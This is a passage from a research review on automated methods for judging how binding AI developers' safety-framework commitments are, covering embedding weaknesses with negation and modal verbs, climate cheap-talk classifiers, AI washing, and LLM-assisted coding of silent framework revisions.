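Extraction is also error-prone. Even the open models that were better at this found the right sentence in both documents only about 40% of the time. When a document didn't discuss the aspect, the larger models correctly returned nothing in about three-quarters of cases. The remaining quarter would be a serious problem for someone comparing safety frameworks, because the program would, for example, return an unrelated passage as if it were about internal audit. A person should read the extracted passages before anyone compares them.

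Naming the aspect also doesn't separate strict commitments from loose ones. After extraction, the program might compare "we will halt development" with "we may halt development", and their cosine similarity would probably still be high.

### Why "not" and "may" barely change an embedding

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear. Sentences with and without "not" occur in similar contexts, as do promises with "must" and "may", so training does little to separate their embeddings. Cao also points out that the usual scale for rating similarity mainly measures topic. Two sentences that share a topic and most details score highly under its definitions, which make no exception for contradictions.

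The problem is worse in longer passages. As a rough illustration, suppose a passage's embedding is the average of its word embeddings, which are vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. If the passage has n different words and one is replaced by a new word, the cosine between the old and new versions is (n − 1) ÷ n. That is 0.95 for a 20-word sentence and 0.995 for a 200-word chunk. Real models adjust each word's embedding to its context, so a single "not" can have more effect than this, but experiments show that it often has too little.

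Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models rated the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equally close. In a larger set of sentences, about 23% of the time, the original was closer to its negation than to a sentence people had rated as nearly equivalent.

Hedging causes similar trouble. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a widely used embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has an example closer to policy language, a long sentence about scholarship funding that "may be available". The cosine between this sentence and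 a version that says "may very well be available" was 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

Newer models still have these weaknesses. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embedding models would match a translated text to its English original or to a version with one change in meaning. The models detected negation most easily and did worse when the researchers swapped who did what to whom. In a framework, such a swap could turn "the company audits its supplier" into "the supplier audits the company". Accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence in the paragraph had changed. Larger models did not outperform smaller ones.

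The clearest evidence on duties comes from Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*. Baral made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, changing "doit" (must) to "peut" (may), for instance, or "before" to "after". Because models use different parts of the scale, Baral measured how much of its own range each one used:

margin = (score for identical pair − score for edited pair) ÷ (score for identical pair − score for unrelated pair)

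A margin of 1 means the model rates the edited clause as unrelated to the original, and 0 means the edit made no difference. The table includes one typical embedding model, a language model used as a judge, and an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another.

| | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedding (LaBSE)** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
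| **Language-model judge** | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| **Entailment model** | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The seven embedding-based measures had margins between 0.02 and 0.04. A simple count of shared words did better, at 0.08. The entailment model did best, but Baral warns that such models train on many examples of negation and contrasting words, so it may have detected the form of the edits rather than their legal effect. The language-model judge was more sensitive to a duty becoming an option, where it gave the edited clauses 4.7 out of 10, than to an option becoming a duty, where it gave them 8.0.

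Retraining can help with negation, but it may not help with commitments. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet on sentences with negated and hedged versions. Its score on one negation test rose from 8 to 41, while its average on retrieval tasks fell from 43 to 36. Their training treated a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", as similar to the original, "I will go to school". That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone measuring commitments needs those two sentences to be far apart.

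Embeddings do contain some information about negation. Cao improved results without retraining the model by giving more weight to the numbers in the embeddings that changed most between paraphrases and negations. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that match text with images, adding "not" shifts the embeddings of different phrases in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score captures this direction poorly. A classifier trained on the embeddings might therefore detect a weakened promise that cosine similarity misses.

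### A test with "must", "may" and "unless"

Before using embeddings to compare commitments, researchers can check whether their embedding model is sensitive to the words that determine a commitment's force. The test needs perhaps 50 clauses from real frameworks. For each clause, the researcher writes one version that changes its force and a paraphrase that preserves it, as in these invented examples.

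| Original | Different force | Same force |
|---|---|---|
| We must pause training if the model crosses the threshold. | We may pause training if the model crosses the threshold. | If the model goes over the limit, we have to suspend training. |
| We will release the model unless the test finds a serious risk. | We will release the model if the test finds a serious risk. | The model will go out, except where testing reveals a grave danger. |
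| We will report every incident to the regulator. | We will report every incident to the regulator unless we decide otherwise. | The regulator will hear from us about all incidents. |

The researcher then scores each original against itself, both rewritten versions and an unrelated clause from the same framework. Suppose the cosines for the first row are 1.00 for the original, 0.98 for the "may" version, 0.90 for the paraphrase and 0.30 for the unrelated clause. Baral's formula then gives a margin of 0.03 (0.02 ÷ 0.70) for the change in force and 0.14 (0.10 ÷ 0.70) for the change in wording. With this model, harmless rewording therefore lowers the score five times as much as the loss of a duty does.

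A measure of strictness should move further when a promise's force changes than when the promise is paraphrased, and it should do so in nearly every set. Doing so in only half of them is no better than chance. No particular margin is correct, since a weakened promise still has something in common with the original. Baral didn't include paraphrases and lists this as a limitation, so even the entailment model's margin of 0.67 may partly reflect a tendency to react to any change.

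"We must not release the model" and "we may not release the model" can both be prohibitions, so they aren't a clean test of whether a method can tell "must" from "may". Entailment models need testing in both directions. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, states in its labelling rules that a permission does not imply an obligation, so "must" does not follow from "may". The reverse inference is usually sound, because a company that must do something is normally allowed to do it. Testing only whether "must" implies "may" could therefore miss a promise that has been weakened from "must" to "may".

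The researcher should then repeat the test with each clause inside a full-length chunk, and again with the entire scoring procedure. If a document's score comes only from its best-matching chunk, changing "must" to "may" in any other chunk usually won't change the score.

A model that fails because its similarity scores barely change when a commitment says "may" can still help compare two versions of a framework. For the same reason, it will probably match Google DeepMind's original rule on updating safety cases with the weaker version that replaced it. A word-by-word comparison can then flag the changed verb and the added condition for a person to read.

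## Classifiers trained to spot vague promises: the evidence from climate reporting

Cosine similarity barely changes when "must" becomes "may", but researchers can train a classifier on the distinction that interests them. They label some passages by hand, such as "specific" or "vague", and the software learns to predict the labels of new passages. Much of this work concerns companies' climate reports. Thousands of listed companies have made climate pledges, many have done so for years, and their greenhouse gas emissions measure their conduct independently of the pledges' wording. This makes climate reporting the best available test of whether software can identify promises that companies don't act on.

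### How the cheap talk index works

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, scored the annual reports of companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in developed countries. Their tool, ClimateBERT, began as a small general-purpose language model. They trained it further on about two million paragraphs from news stories, research abstracts and company reports, then fine-tuned it on paragraphs that people had labelled. The scoring has four steps:

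1. **Find the climate paragraphs.** A classifier discards paragraphs that aren't about climate change, climate policy or the environment.
2. **Find the commitments.** Another classifier keeps paragraphs that contain a target for the future or an action the company has already taken.
3. **Judge specificity.** A paragraph is specific if it gives "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details" that bear on the company's operations, strategy or objectives.
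4. **Take the ratio.** The cheap talk index is the number of non-specific commitment paragraphs divided by the number of all commitment paragraphs.

If a report has 40 climate paragraphs, 20 of them contain commitments or actions, and 12 of those 20 are vague, its index is 12/20, or 0.60. A company that stops writing about the climate has no commitments to count, so it gets no score.

The index covers only part of what makes wording binding. "We may cut emissions at our Leeds plant by 12% by 2030" could count as specific because it is detailed, although the word "may" means it promises nothing. The index also combines promises with reports of past actions, so a company that describes last year's new boilers in detail lowers its index without committing itself to anything.

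The researchers applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for the years 2010 to 2020. They chose these over sustainability reports partly because annual reports are legally binding, which gives companies more reason to be accurate. Bingler and colleagues' plain-language account of the results says that climate commitments grew by nearly 20% over the period and cheap talk by almost 80%. Among financial companies, commitments grew by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

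### What went with cheap talk

Bingler and colleagues gave detailed estimates in slides from the working-paper stage. The regressions compare companies in the same sector and year, and the ranges cover different sets of control variables. "n.s." means not significant at the 5% level.

| | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Index of companies that support the TCFD** | +0.03 to +0.08 | +0.02 (n.s.) to +0.08 |
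| **Index of Climate Action 100+ targets** | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| **Index of companies with science-based targets** | n.s. | n.s. |
| **Index, per unit of negative news** | +0.15 | +0.19 to +0.21 |
| **Negative news, per unit of the previous year's index** | +0.006 (n.s.) | +0.011 to +0.012 |
| **Growth in total emissions, per unit of index** | −0.02 (n.s.) | +0.32 |

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) wrote voluntary reporting guidelines. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD had a share of cheap talk that was three to eight percentage points higher over the full period. This fits the same team's earlier paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), which concluded that companies' support for the guidelines was mostly cheap talk.

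Climate Action 100+ is a group of investors that presses selected companies to act on climate change. Its targets had four to six points less cheap talk than other companies. The pressure may explain the difference, but the investors mostly chose heavy emitters, which may write more specifically anyway.

Companies with more negative environmental news coverage made vaguer commitments. In the later period, vaguer commitments also preceded more negative coverage.

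The emissions result is less solid than the paper's abstract suggests. The index had no significant relationship with emissions growth over the whole decade, but it had a strong one from 2017 to 2020. In those years, a company with an index ten points higher had total emissions that grew about 3.2 percentage points faster, if the slides express growth as a proportion. Total emissions include those of suppliers and customers, which companies control least and often don't report. For emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, the estimate for the same years was 0.07 (not significant) in one version and 0.13 (significant) in another.

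The equation also pairs each year's index with the same year's change in emissions, so it doesn't test whether vague promises predict what a company does next.

### What a link with emissions can validate

If the link in the later years is real, the index carries some information about conduct, which is more than anyone has established for AI safety frameworks. But the link would not prove that the index measures vagueness. For example, fast-growing companies might have both rising emissions and new sustainability departments that haven't worked out the details yet.

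The link also wouldn't show that any company broke a promise. Emissions rise when a company buys a competitor and fall when it sells a factory, regardless of the wording in its annual report. And an index could measure vague wording perfectly yet have no link with emissions, if companies ignored their specific promises as often as their vague ones.

Companies with science-based targets scored no lower on the cheap talk index than other companies. This result is a useful check because it doesn't depend on emissions. An outside body verifies the targets, so these companies should have something specific to write about. Either they describe their verified targets vaguely, or the classifier misses some of what makes a target specific.

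Other evidence suggests that talk can predict action. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022, last revised in 2026) studied the earnings calls of 4,921 companies, in which managers present results and take questions from analysts. When companies talked about the climate more than expected for their size, sector and other characteristics, the extra talk predicted later cuts in their carbon dioxide emissions. Unscripted answers were the strongest predictor. In industries such as energy, the cuts took longer to appear, so a researcher who checked too early would have mistaken slow implementation for symbolism.

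These findings don't contradict the cheap talk index, since they concern how much managers say, while the index measures how vaguely companies write. But they show that saying a lot isn't in itself a sign of bad faith.

Emissions are also the wrong measure of conduct for some businesses. A bank affects the climate mainly through the companies it finances, so a blog post from ECGI, a European research network on corporate governance, compares banks' environmental reporting with their lending. Banks that overemphasised the environment in their reporting lent no more to green companies than other banks did, and were more likely to lend to polluting ones.

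### When coders disagree about what is specific

The specificity label is central to the index and is also its weakest point. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who labelled paragraphs for specificity reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.17. If they used the two labels about equally often, they disagreed on roughly 41% of paragraphs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

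The definition leaves coders a lot of room for judgment. One paragraph in the dataset describes a fund that uses "a series of proprietary 'red lines'" to exclude the worst environmental performers. A coder could call this specific because the fund follows a definite procedure, or vague because it doesn't disclose the lines. Safety frameworks that mention thresholds without stating them raise the same problem. In their plain-language account, Bingler and colleagues describe specific commitments as "numerical and quantifiable", a narrower test than their label definition.

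ClimateBERT's F1 score on specificity was 77%. An older kind of classifier scored 76%, and another that used only word counts scored 75%. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) later repeated the comparison with cleaned data. The general-purpose model that ClimateBERT was built from scored 77.5% after fine-tuning, and a word-count method scored 72.4%, each give or take about five points. The extra climate training therefore seems to add little on this task, and even the advantage over word counts is uncertain.

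The coders barely agreed on the labels, but their disagreement can't have been pure chance, because ClimateBERT predicted the labels too well. If coders always agreed on the clear paragraphs and labelled the rest at random, then with balanced labels, alpha would equal the share of clear paragraphs. At an alpha of 0.17, a perfect classifier would get the clear 17% right and half of the remaining 83%, or about 59% in total, which is much lower than ClimateBERT's score.

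A likelier explanation is that each coder applied a personal standard fairly consistently, and the final labels reflect some compromise between those standards. A model can learn that compromise, but it can also learn shortcuts, such as treating any paragraph with a percentage as specific. Its F1 score measures how well it reproduces the compromise on new paragraphs, not whether the compromise is a good definition of specificity. Another team of coders with the same instructions might have produced a different index.

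The commitment label has a related problem, because its written instructions don't explain how to treat a company's values or existing procedures. A fine-tuned model scored 81.9% on this label, while GPT-4o-mini, given only a prompt based on the instructions, scored 67.2%. Calamai and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models do well partly because they learn conventions that the coders agreed on but never wrote down. If so, anyone who uses the resulting index is relying on conventions they can't read.

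The labels still have some value. In 150 reports from large German companies, *Detecting Greenwashing Hints in ESG Reports* (2025) found that low ClimateBERT specificity was associated with weak support for claims elsewhere in the same report. This is some evidence that the classifier detects more than noise, although both measures come from the text. Random errors also tend to cancel out when researchers average thousands of reports, but they matter much more in a score for a single company. A consistent bias affects both the average and the single score.

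### No collection of proven greenwashing

Calamai and colleagues' survey covers 61 works on detecting greenwashing, the practice of misleading the public about one's environmental record. Software now does some of the component tasks very well. The best models score above 90% at deciding whether a passage concerns the climate, and they sort passages by topic nearly as well. Simple keyword methods often come close, which suggests that these tasks mostly require recognising vocabulary.

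Models perform worse when the task needs judgement. They do poorly at identifying fallacious arguments about the climate. On one dataset of companies' positions on climate policy, scores ranged from 31% to 57%, depending on how strictly the researchers counted. Coders looking for environmental claims agreed more on marketing tweets, which usually make sense on their own (alpha = 0.82), than on paragraphs from company reports (alpha = 0.47).

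The survey's most important finding is that nobody has a dataset of verified greenwashing. Researchers test whether software can detect vagueness, optimism or evasive rhetoric and assume that these go with deception, but they have few confirmed cases to check this assumption against. Labelling a company's statement as deceptive takes expertise and carries legal risk, so Calamai and colleagues recommend collecting judgements from courts, regulators and investigative journalists.

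*EmeraldMind* (2025) found only one relevant public dataset, and only 51 of its 91 claims were usable. It therefore used a language model to write 620 truthful and misleading claims based on news articles. A detector that does well on these claims may have learned to recognize greenwashing as a language model writes it, which could differ from how companies write it.

Capetz, Chance and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing*, asked experts to label ten paragraphs and fitted a formula to the results:

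risk = 0.71 × positive tone + 0.14 × commitment − 0.86 × specificity − 0.71 × hedging

Each term is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Hedging lowers the risk because the researchers regarded it as normal legal caution, whereas in a safety commitment a hedge usually weakens the promise. They used the formula to label more than 1,300 passages and trained a classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy of 86% on new reports therefore mainly shows that it can reproduce the formula's labels.

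Two of the ten original paragraphs had identical values on all four features, so no formula based on those features could have separated them. The experts gave them opposite labels because they thought one company was obscuring its risks, while the other, a cement maker, openly admitted that its industry was a heavy polluter.

### Specific wording and imitation among 828 companies

In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) applied the ClimateBERT classifiers to one recent report from each of 828 US-listed companies. They wanted to know whether the companies' climate language matched their emissions or merely copied other companies' language.

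The researchers first used keywords to find climate paragraphs, then gave each report an overall label using thresholds they had set by hand. A report counted as "commitment" if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs contained a commitment, and as "specific" if more than 40% were specific. The threshold for tone and emissions targets was 30%. A report could therefore count as specific even if 59% of its climate paragraphs were vague, while one with 61% would count as general.

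Under these rules, 86.5% of companies made commitments and 77.6% were specific. The share of companies with specific reports rose from 66% in the lowest class of direct emissions to 100% in the highest, although Hassani and colleagues had expected heavy emitters to be vaguer. Using specificity as a sign of good conduct would therefore have given the heaviest emitters the best marks. This is compatible with Bingler and colleagues' result, which concerns the growth of emissions rather than their level, but it shows that the choice between these two measures can greatly affect the conclusion.

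Companies of different sizes, sectors and emission levels wrote in similar ways, which Hassani and colleagues interpret as a sign of imitation. This is plausible, since companies read each other's reports, but the study covers each company only once, so it can't show who copied whom. The similarity could also come from common reporting rules, or from coarse labels that put more than three-quarters of companies in the same category. Hassani and colleagues also tried to estimate emissions from the language scores and concluded that it wasn't feasible without further data on performance.

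Some of the figures are unreliable. The paper elsewhere gives the share of companies with commitments as 70.3%. It also gives the share of committed companies that were specific as 28.4%, but its tables show 83.1%. The description of the rule for targets appears to swap two labels, so that a report dominated by net-zero pledges would count as "reduction" and one dominated by reduction targets would count as "net-zero". If the software followed that description, the 76% of companies recorded as having net-zero targets actually had ordinary reduction targets.

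### Talk about AI and investment in AI

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) comes closer to the subject of AI, although it concerns Chinese companies' boasts about using the technology, not promises to make it safe. Wen and Guo looked for "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its AI capabilities to impress investors, using quarterly data from 2018 to mid-2025 on about 2,300 listed companies outside finance and information technology.

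Their measure of talk starts with how prominently AI terms feature in a company's reports and presentations. A model that can read images then rates, from 0 to 1, how far the text exaggerates what the accompanying charts show:

talk score = keyword prominence × (1 + exaggeration)

A company with a keyword prominence of 2, detailed performance charts and an exaggeration rating of 0.1 scores 2.2. A company with the same prominence but stock images and a rating of 0.9 scores 3.8. On 500 documents, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human annotators' ratings, which is far more encouraging than the agreement on climate specificity.

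The investment measure combines the share of a company's new patents that are for inventions, its spending on software and data assets, and the share of its pay that goes to technical research staff. These figures are harder to inflate than claims in a slide presentation, but they partly measure innovation in general. A drug company could score well on patents and research pay without investing much in AI.

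Companies that talked more about AI also invested more in the following year. A talk score one standard deviation higher was associated with investment about 0.05 standard deviations higher one quarter later. When Wen and Guo added firm fixed effects, which compare each company only with itself at other times, the estimate fell to 0.003. Some companies do more of both, but an increase in a company's own talk barely predicted its next investments. Among companies that had difficulty raising money, more talk preceded slightly less investment.

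Wen and Guo flagged a company as AI washing when its talk was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next year was in the bottom half. The rule flagged 12.4% of the quarterly observations. But it would flag about 15% (0.30 × 0.50) if talk and investment were unrelated, so the figure mostly reflects the researchers' choice of cutoffs and isn't an estimate of how many companies deceive investors.

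### What carries over to a dozen AI developers

The stepwise design of the cheap talk index would work for safety frameworks. A program could find the passages on halting development, separate promises from descriptions of past work, and then judge the promises, with a person checking each step. The existing specificity classifier wouldn't be suitable because its training examples are about climate, so coders would need to label new ones. The experience with ClimateBERT suggests asking coders narrower questions than whether a passage is specific. They should agree more often on whether a clause names who must act, or whether it gives a number or a date. Researchers would still have to measure that agreement before training a new classifier.

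The statistical evidence is much harder to reproduce. With twelve developers, a correlation between wording and conduct must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.1, a researcher would need nearly 800 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it.

AI safety also has no common unit for combining a skipped test, a late report and a weak safeguard, whereas every company's emissions can be given in tonnes of carbon, even if some of the figures are estimates. Counting disasters wouldn't help either, because a developer could neglect its precautions for years before anything went wrong. Spending on safety might be a rough substitute, much as Wen and Guo used investment, but developers would have to publish comparable figures for staff and computing.

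Wen and Guo's result also suggests checking whether a developer's conduct changes after it tightens or loosens the wording of its framework. This would be more informative than ranking developers against each other, because a cautious company might both write a strict framework and run careful tests, without the framework causing the tests. Each developer has published only a few versions of its framework, so a researcher can read every revision and compare it with what the company did next, without training a classifier.

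## Language models as coders of commitments

A classifier for safety commitments would need many labelled passages for training, and a dozen frameworks can't supply that many. A large language model can work from written instructions instead. The researcher gives it a framework and the codebook a human coder would use, and asks it to find and label every commitment. This method comes closest of all the automated ones to reading a clause as a lawyer would, but the researcher still has to test whether the model reads the clause correctly.

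### From codebook to label

The full procedure has six steps, although many studies skip one or two of them.

1. **Freeze the codebook.** The researcher defines a commitment, lists the labels and settles borderline cases before the final coding, so that nobody can bend the rules toward an expected result.
2. **Extract the commitments.** The model or the researcher lists every commitment in the document, so that later coders label the same items.
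3. **Label and quote.** For each commitment, the model gives a label, a reason, a confidence rating and the exact words that support the label.
4. **Check the quotations.** A simple program searches the document for each quotation and catches any that the model invented.
5. **Repeat the coding.** Fresh runs label the same items without access to the earlier labels.
6. **Adjudicate.** A person reads the disputed and low-confidence items against the document and decides.

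Here is one coded item from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, which used this procedure to compare successive versions of safety frameworks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Microsoft's earlier text** | "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" of possible improvements |
| **Microsoft's later text** | "At least every twelve months", with the rest unchanged |
| **Microsoft's account of the change** | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
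| **Outcome** | Weakened |
| **Announced?** | Partly, because Microsoft names the subject but not the direction |

A count of firm verbs would miss this change because "will" appears in both versions, and the cosine similarity between the two sentences would probably be close to 1. A language model can recognise that a yearly review is a weaker promise than a six-monthly one. It can also tell "unless" from "if", and connect a promise with an exemption ten pages later if the researcher supplies the whole document. The quotation makes each judgement quick to check, but the label can be wrong even when the quotation is genuine.

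Studies differ in how they divide coding between people and models. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), three people coded every item independently, and the models only retrieved sources, suggested how rules might apply and checked consistency. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a model coded the whole collection of research papers from a frozen codebook, and the researchers then measured its agreement with independent human judgements on a sample.

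### Does the model follow the codebook?

A model can reach the right label without following the written rules, for instance by guessing from the label's name. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four small open models on news reports of political events. The codebook separates promises from completed acts, so "promised aid" counts as an agreement and "sent humanitarian supplies" counts as aid. Given only the names of the 15 categories, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.46. Short definitions raised the average to 0.57, and examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.63.

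He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook without changing their wording. The models changed their answers on 21% of the reports, but their accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman, 2024) had also found that small open models had trouble following codebooks, and that further training on labelled examples helped substantially. Today's leading models are far more capable and may be more consistent, but reversing the codebook is easy enough to try with any of them.

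The codebook may also be at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for classifying how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. After several rounds of training and discussion, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many hard cases in conversation without writing the answers down, so a model working from the codebook would lack those answers too.

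Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten examples of each common type of disagreement between human and model labels before concluding that the model is wrong. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If the rule supports the model's label, the human label needs checking. If the rule is unclear, the researcher should rewrite it and test the new wording on documents not used in the revision. When Tai and Li did this with two published codebooks, the rewritten rules reduced the errors they were meant to fix.

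### How Zhu measured silent revision

Companies revise their frameworks often, and most readers rely on the company's announcement or changelog to learn what changed. Zhu wanted to know how much these readers would miss. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, along with the developers' own accounts of their revisions. Developers had replaced nine of the files without adding a new version label. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 commitments to code.

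A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Statements such as "we test every model" count as firm commitments, because in a policy document the present tense describes a standing practice. Each commitment gets one of six outcomes:

- **Retained:** nothing material changed.
- **Strengthened:** it now binds the developer more tightly.
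- **Weakened:** it binds the developer less tightly. A change that goes both ways also counts as weakened.
- **Removed:** it has gone.
- **Relocated:** it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.
- **Added:** it has no counterpart in the older version.

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm the duty is, what the developer must disclose, or what follows from a result. The coder then uses the developer's account alone to classify each material change as announced, partly announced, or silent. A change is announced if the account says that the commitment, or a group containing it, moved in that direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment or group but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise, it is silent.

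The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It announced 8, partly announced 11 and did not announce 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 24 out of 32, or 75%. The lenient rate, which counts only the 13 that were not announced at all, is 41%.

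One of the 11 partly announced changes concerns a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", which version 3.0 changed to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind's announcement called its threshold definitions "sharpened". Zhu coded the change as weakened because two observers could more easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the new threshold.

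That code is reasonable, but the missing "2x" may not justify it alone. Under Zhu's rules, anything introduced by "e.g." is an illustration, and changing an illustration isn't material unless it alters the rule. Two other changes strengthen the case. "Historical rates" could refer to any period, and the threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research but now covers only one that "has been used" that way. A coder who noticed only the missing number could have chosen the right label for a doubtful reason.

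### What the revisions showed

Developers published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0** | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| **Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0** | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| **OpenAI Beta to 2** | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
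| **Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0** | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| **Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1** | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| **Meta 1.1 to 2** | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| **Microsoft 1 to 2026** | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| **Naver 2024 to 2.0** | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no accounts. Zhu's formula therefore gives no rate for xAI, even though xAI made 88 material changes that readers could find only by comparing the texts. Counting those changes as silent would raise the overall rates to 71% and 43%.

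The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text, because a developer may cover five changed commitments with one line in a changelog. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher rates, counted by commitment, are more relevant to someone who relies on one particular commitment.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure counts mixed changes as weakened, and falls to 70% without them. It also leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became looser.

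Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu argues that this gap fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling better than it fits the idea that changelog writers simply overlook some changes, since they would then miss strengthenings about as often as weakenings. But Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes.

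On the lenient reading, which counts any mention of a change, the gap nearly disappears, because developers mentioned 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. But they were less likely to state the direction of a change when it was a weakening. Describing a mixed group of changes as improvements could produce this pattern by itself, because the coding rules would treat the strengthenings as announced and the weakenings as only partly announced. Such a description still misleads readers, but less seriously than omitting the weakenings would.

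A redline marks every edit to the old text, so by definition it leaves no change silent. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of the five redlined revisions and found five material changes, all marked. If Anthropic had published only its prose accounts of that revision, two of those changes would have been silent on the strict reading.

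Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction. The evidence that longer lists help is weak. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58, but this comes from only eight revisions, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes. The redline supports the proposal better, as does the fact that a complete list would identify every change.

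### How reliable the codes are

A Claude model did the first round of coding with an early version of the codebook. A program confirmed that the model's quotations matched the documents. The next day Zhu froze a revised codebook, which settled six questions and introduced the "partly announced" code. Zhu then read 244 of the 710 items individually, changing 4 outcome codes and 56 announcement codes. A spot check of 45 of the remaining 466 items led to one change, and Zhu accepted the rest.

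Three fresh runs of the same model then coded all 710 items with the revised codebook. They agreed well with each other but less well with Zhu on whether developers had announced their changes (alpha of about 0.70). The runs applied the "partly announced" code much more often than Zhu did. Zhu therefore wrote four clarifications, re-examined all 249 items on which any run disagreed with the existing codes, and had new instances of the model code those items without access to the earlier answers. This revealed disagreements on 92 items, and Zhu changed the codes for 37 of them.

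Together these two steps changed 19 codes for materiality, 43 for outcome and 125 for announcement. The changes included the Microsoft example, which had been coded as announced in the first round. Zhu had accepted that code without reading the item individually. All three runs produced the objection that "adjusting" doesn't specify whether reviews will become more or less frequent.

Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. The table gives alphas for the main checks. The last column covers only changes with an account, which coders had to classify as announced, partly announced or silent.

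| Check | Materiality | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three runs, compared with each other** | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| **Three runs, compared with the final codes** | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| **New instances on the 249 disputed items** | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| **Two other Claude models on 50 items** | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The score of 0.43 understates how well the coders agreed. They agreed on 93% of those items, but nearly all the changes were material, so chance agreement was high as well. The announcement scores of 0.59 to 0.61 are a real weakness because they fall below 0.667, the lowest value that Krippendorff accepts even for tentative conclusions, and the silent revision rate depends directly on this code. The scores of 0.59 and 0.60 are also very uncertain because they are based on only 33 items. The 95% interval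 around 0.59 is 0.30 to 0.82.

Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. That distinction affects the strict rate but not the lenient one, and it is also the source of the difference between weakenings and strengthenings. The re-examination mainly moved changes from silent to partly announced, which affects the lenient rate but not the strict one.

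| | Before re-examination | Final |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rate** | 67% | 64% |
| **Lenient rate** | 53% | 30% |
| **Weakening share of changes to existing commitments** | 77% | 75% |
| **Weakenings silent (strict)** | 75% | 70% |
| **Strengthenings silent (strict)** | 50% | 52% |

The strict rate barely changed, but the lenient rate fell by almost half because Zhu clarified what counts as naming a group of changes. Another careful researcher could define this differently, so the 30% is less certain than its confidence interval of 26% to 35% suggests.

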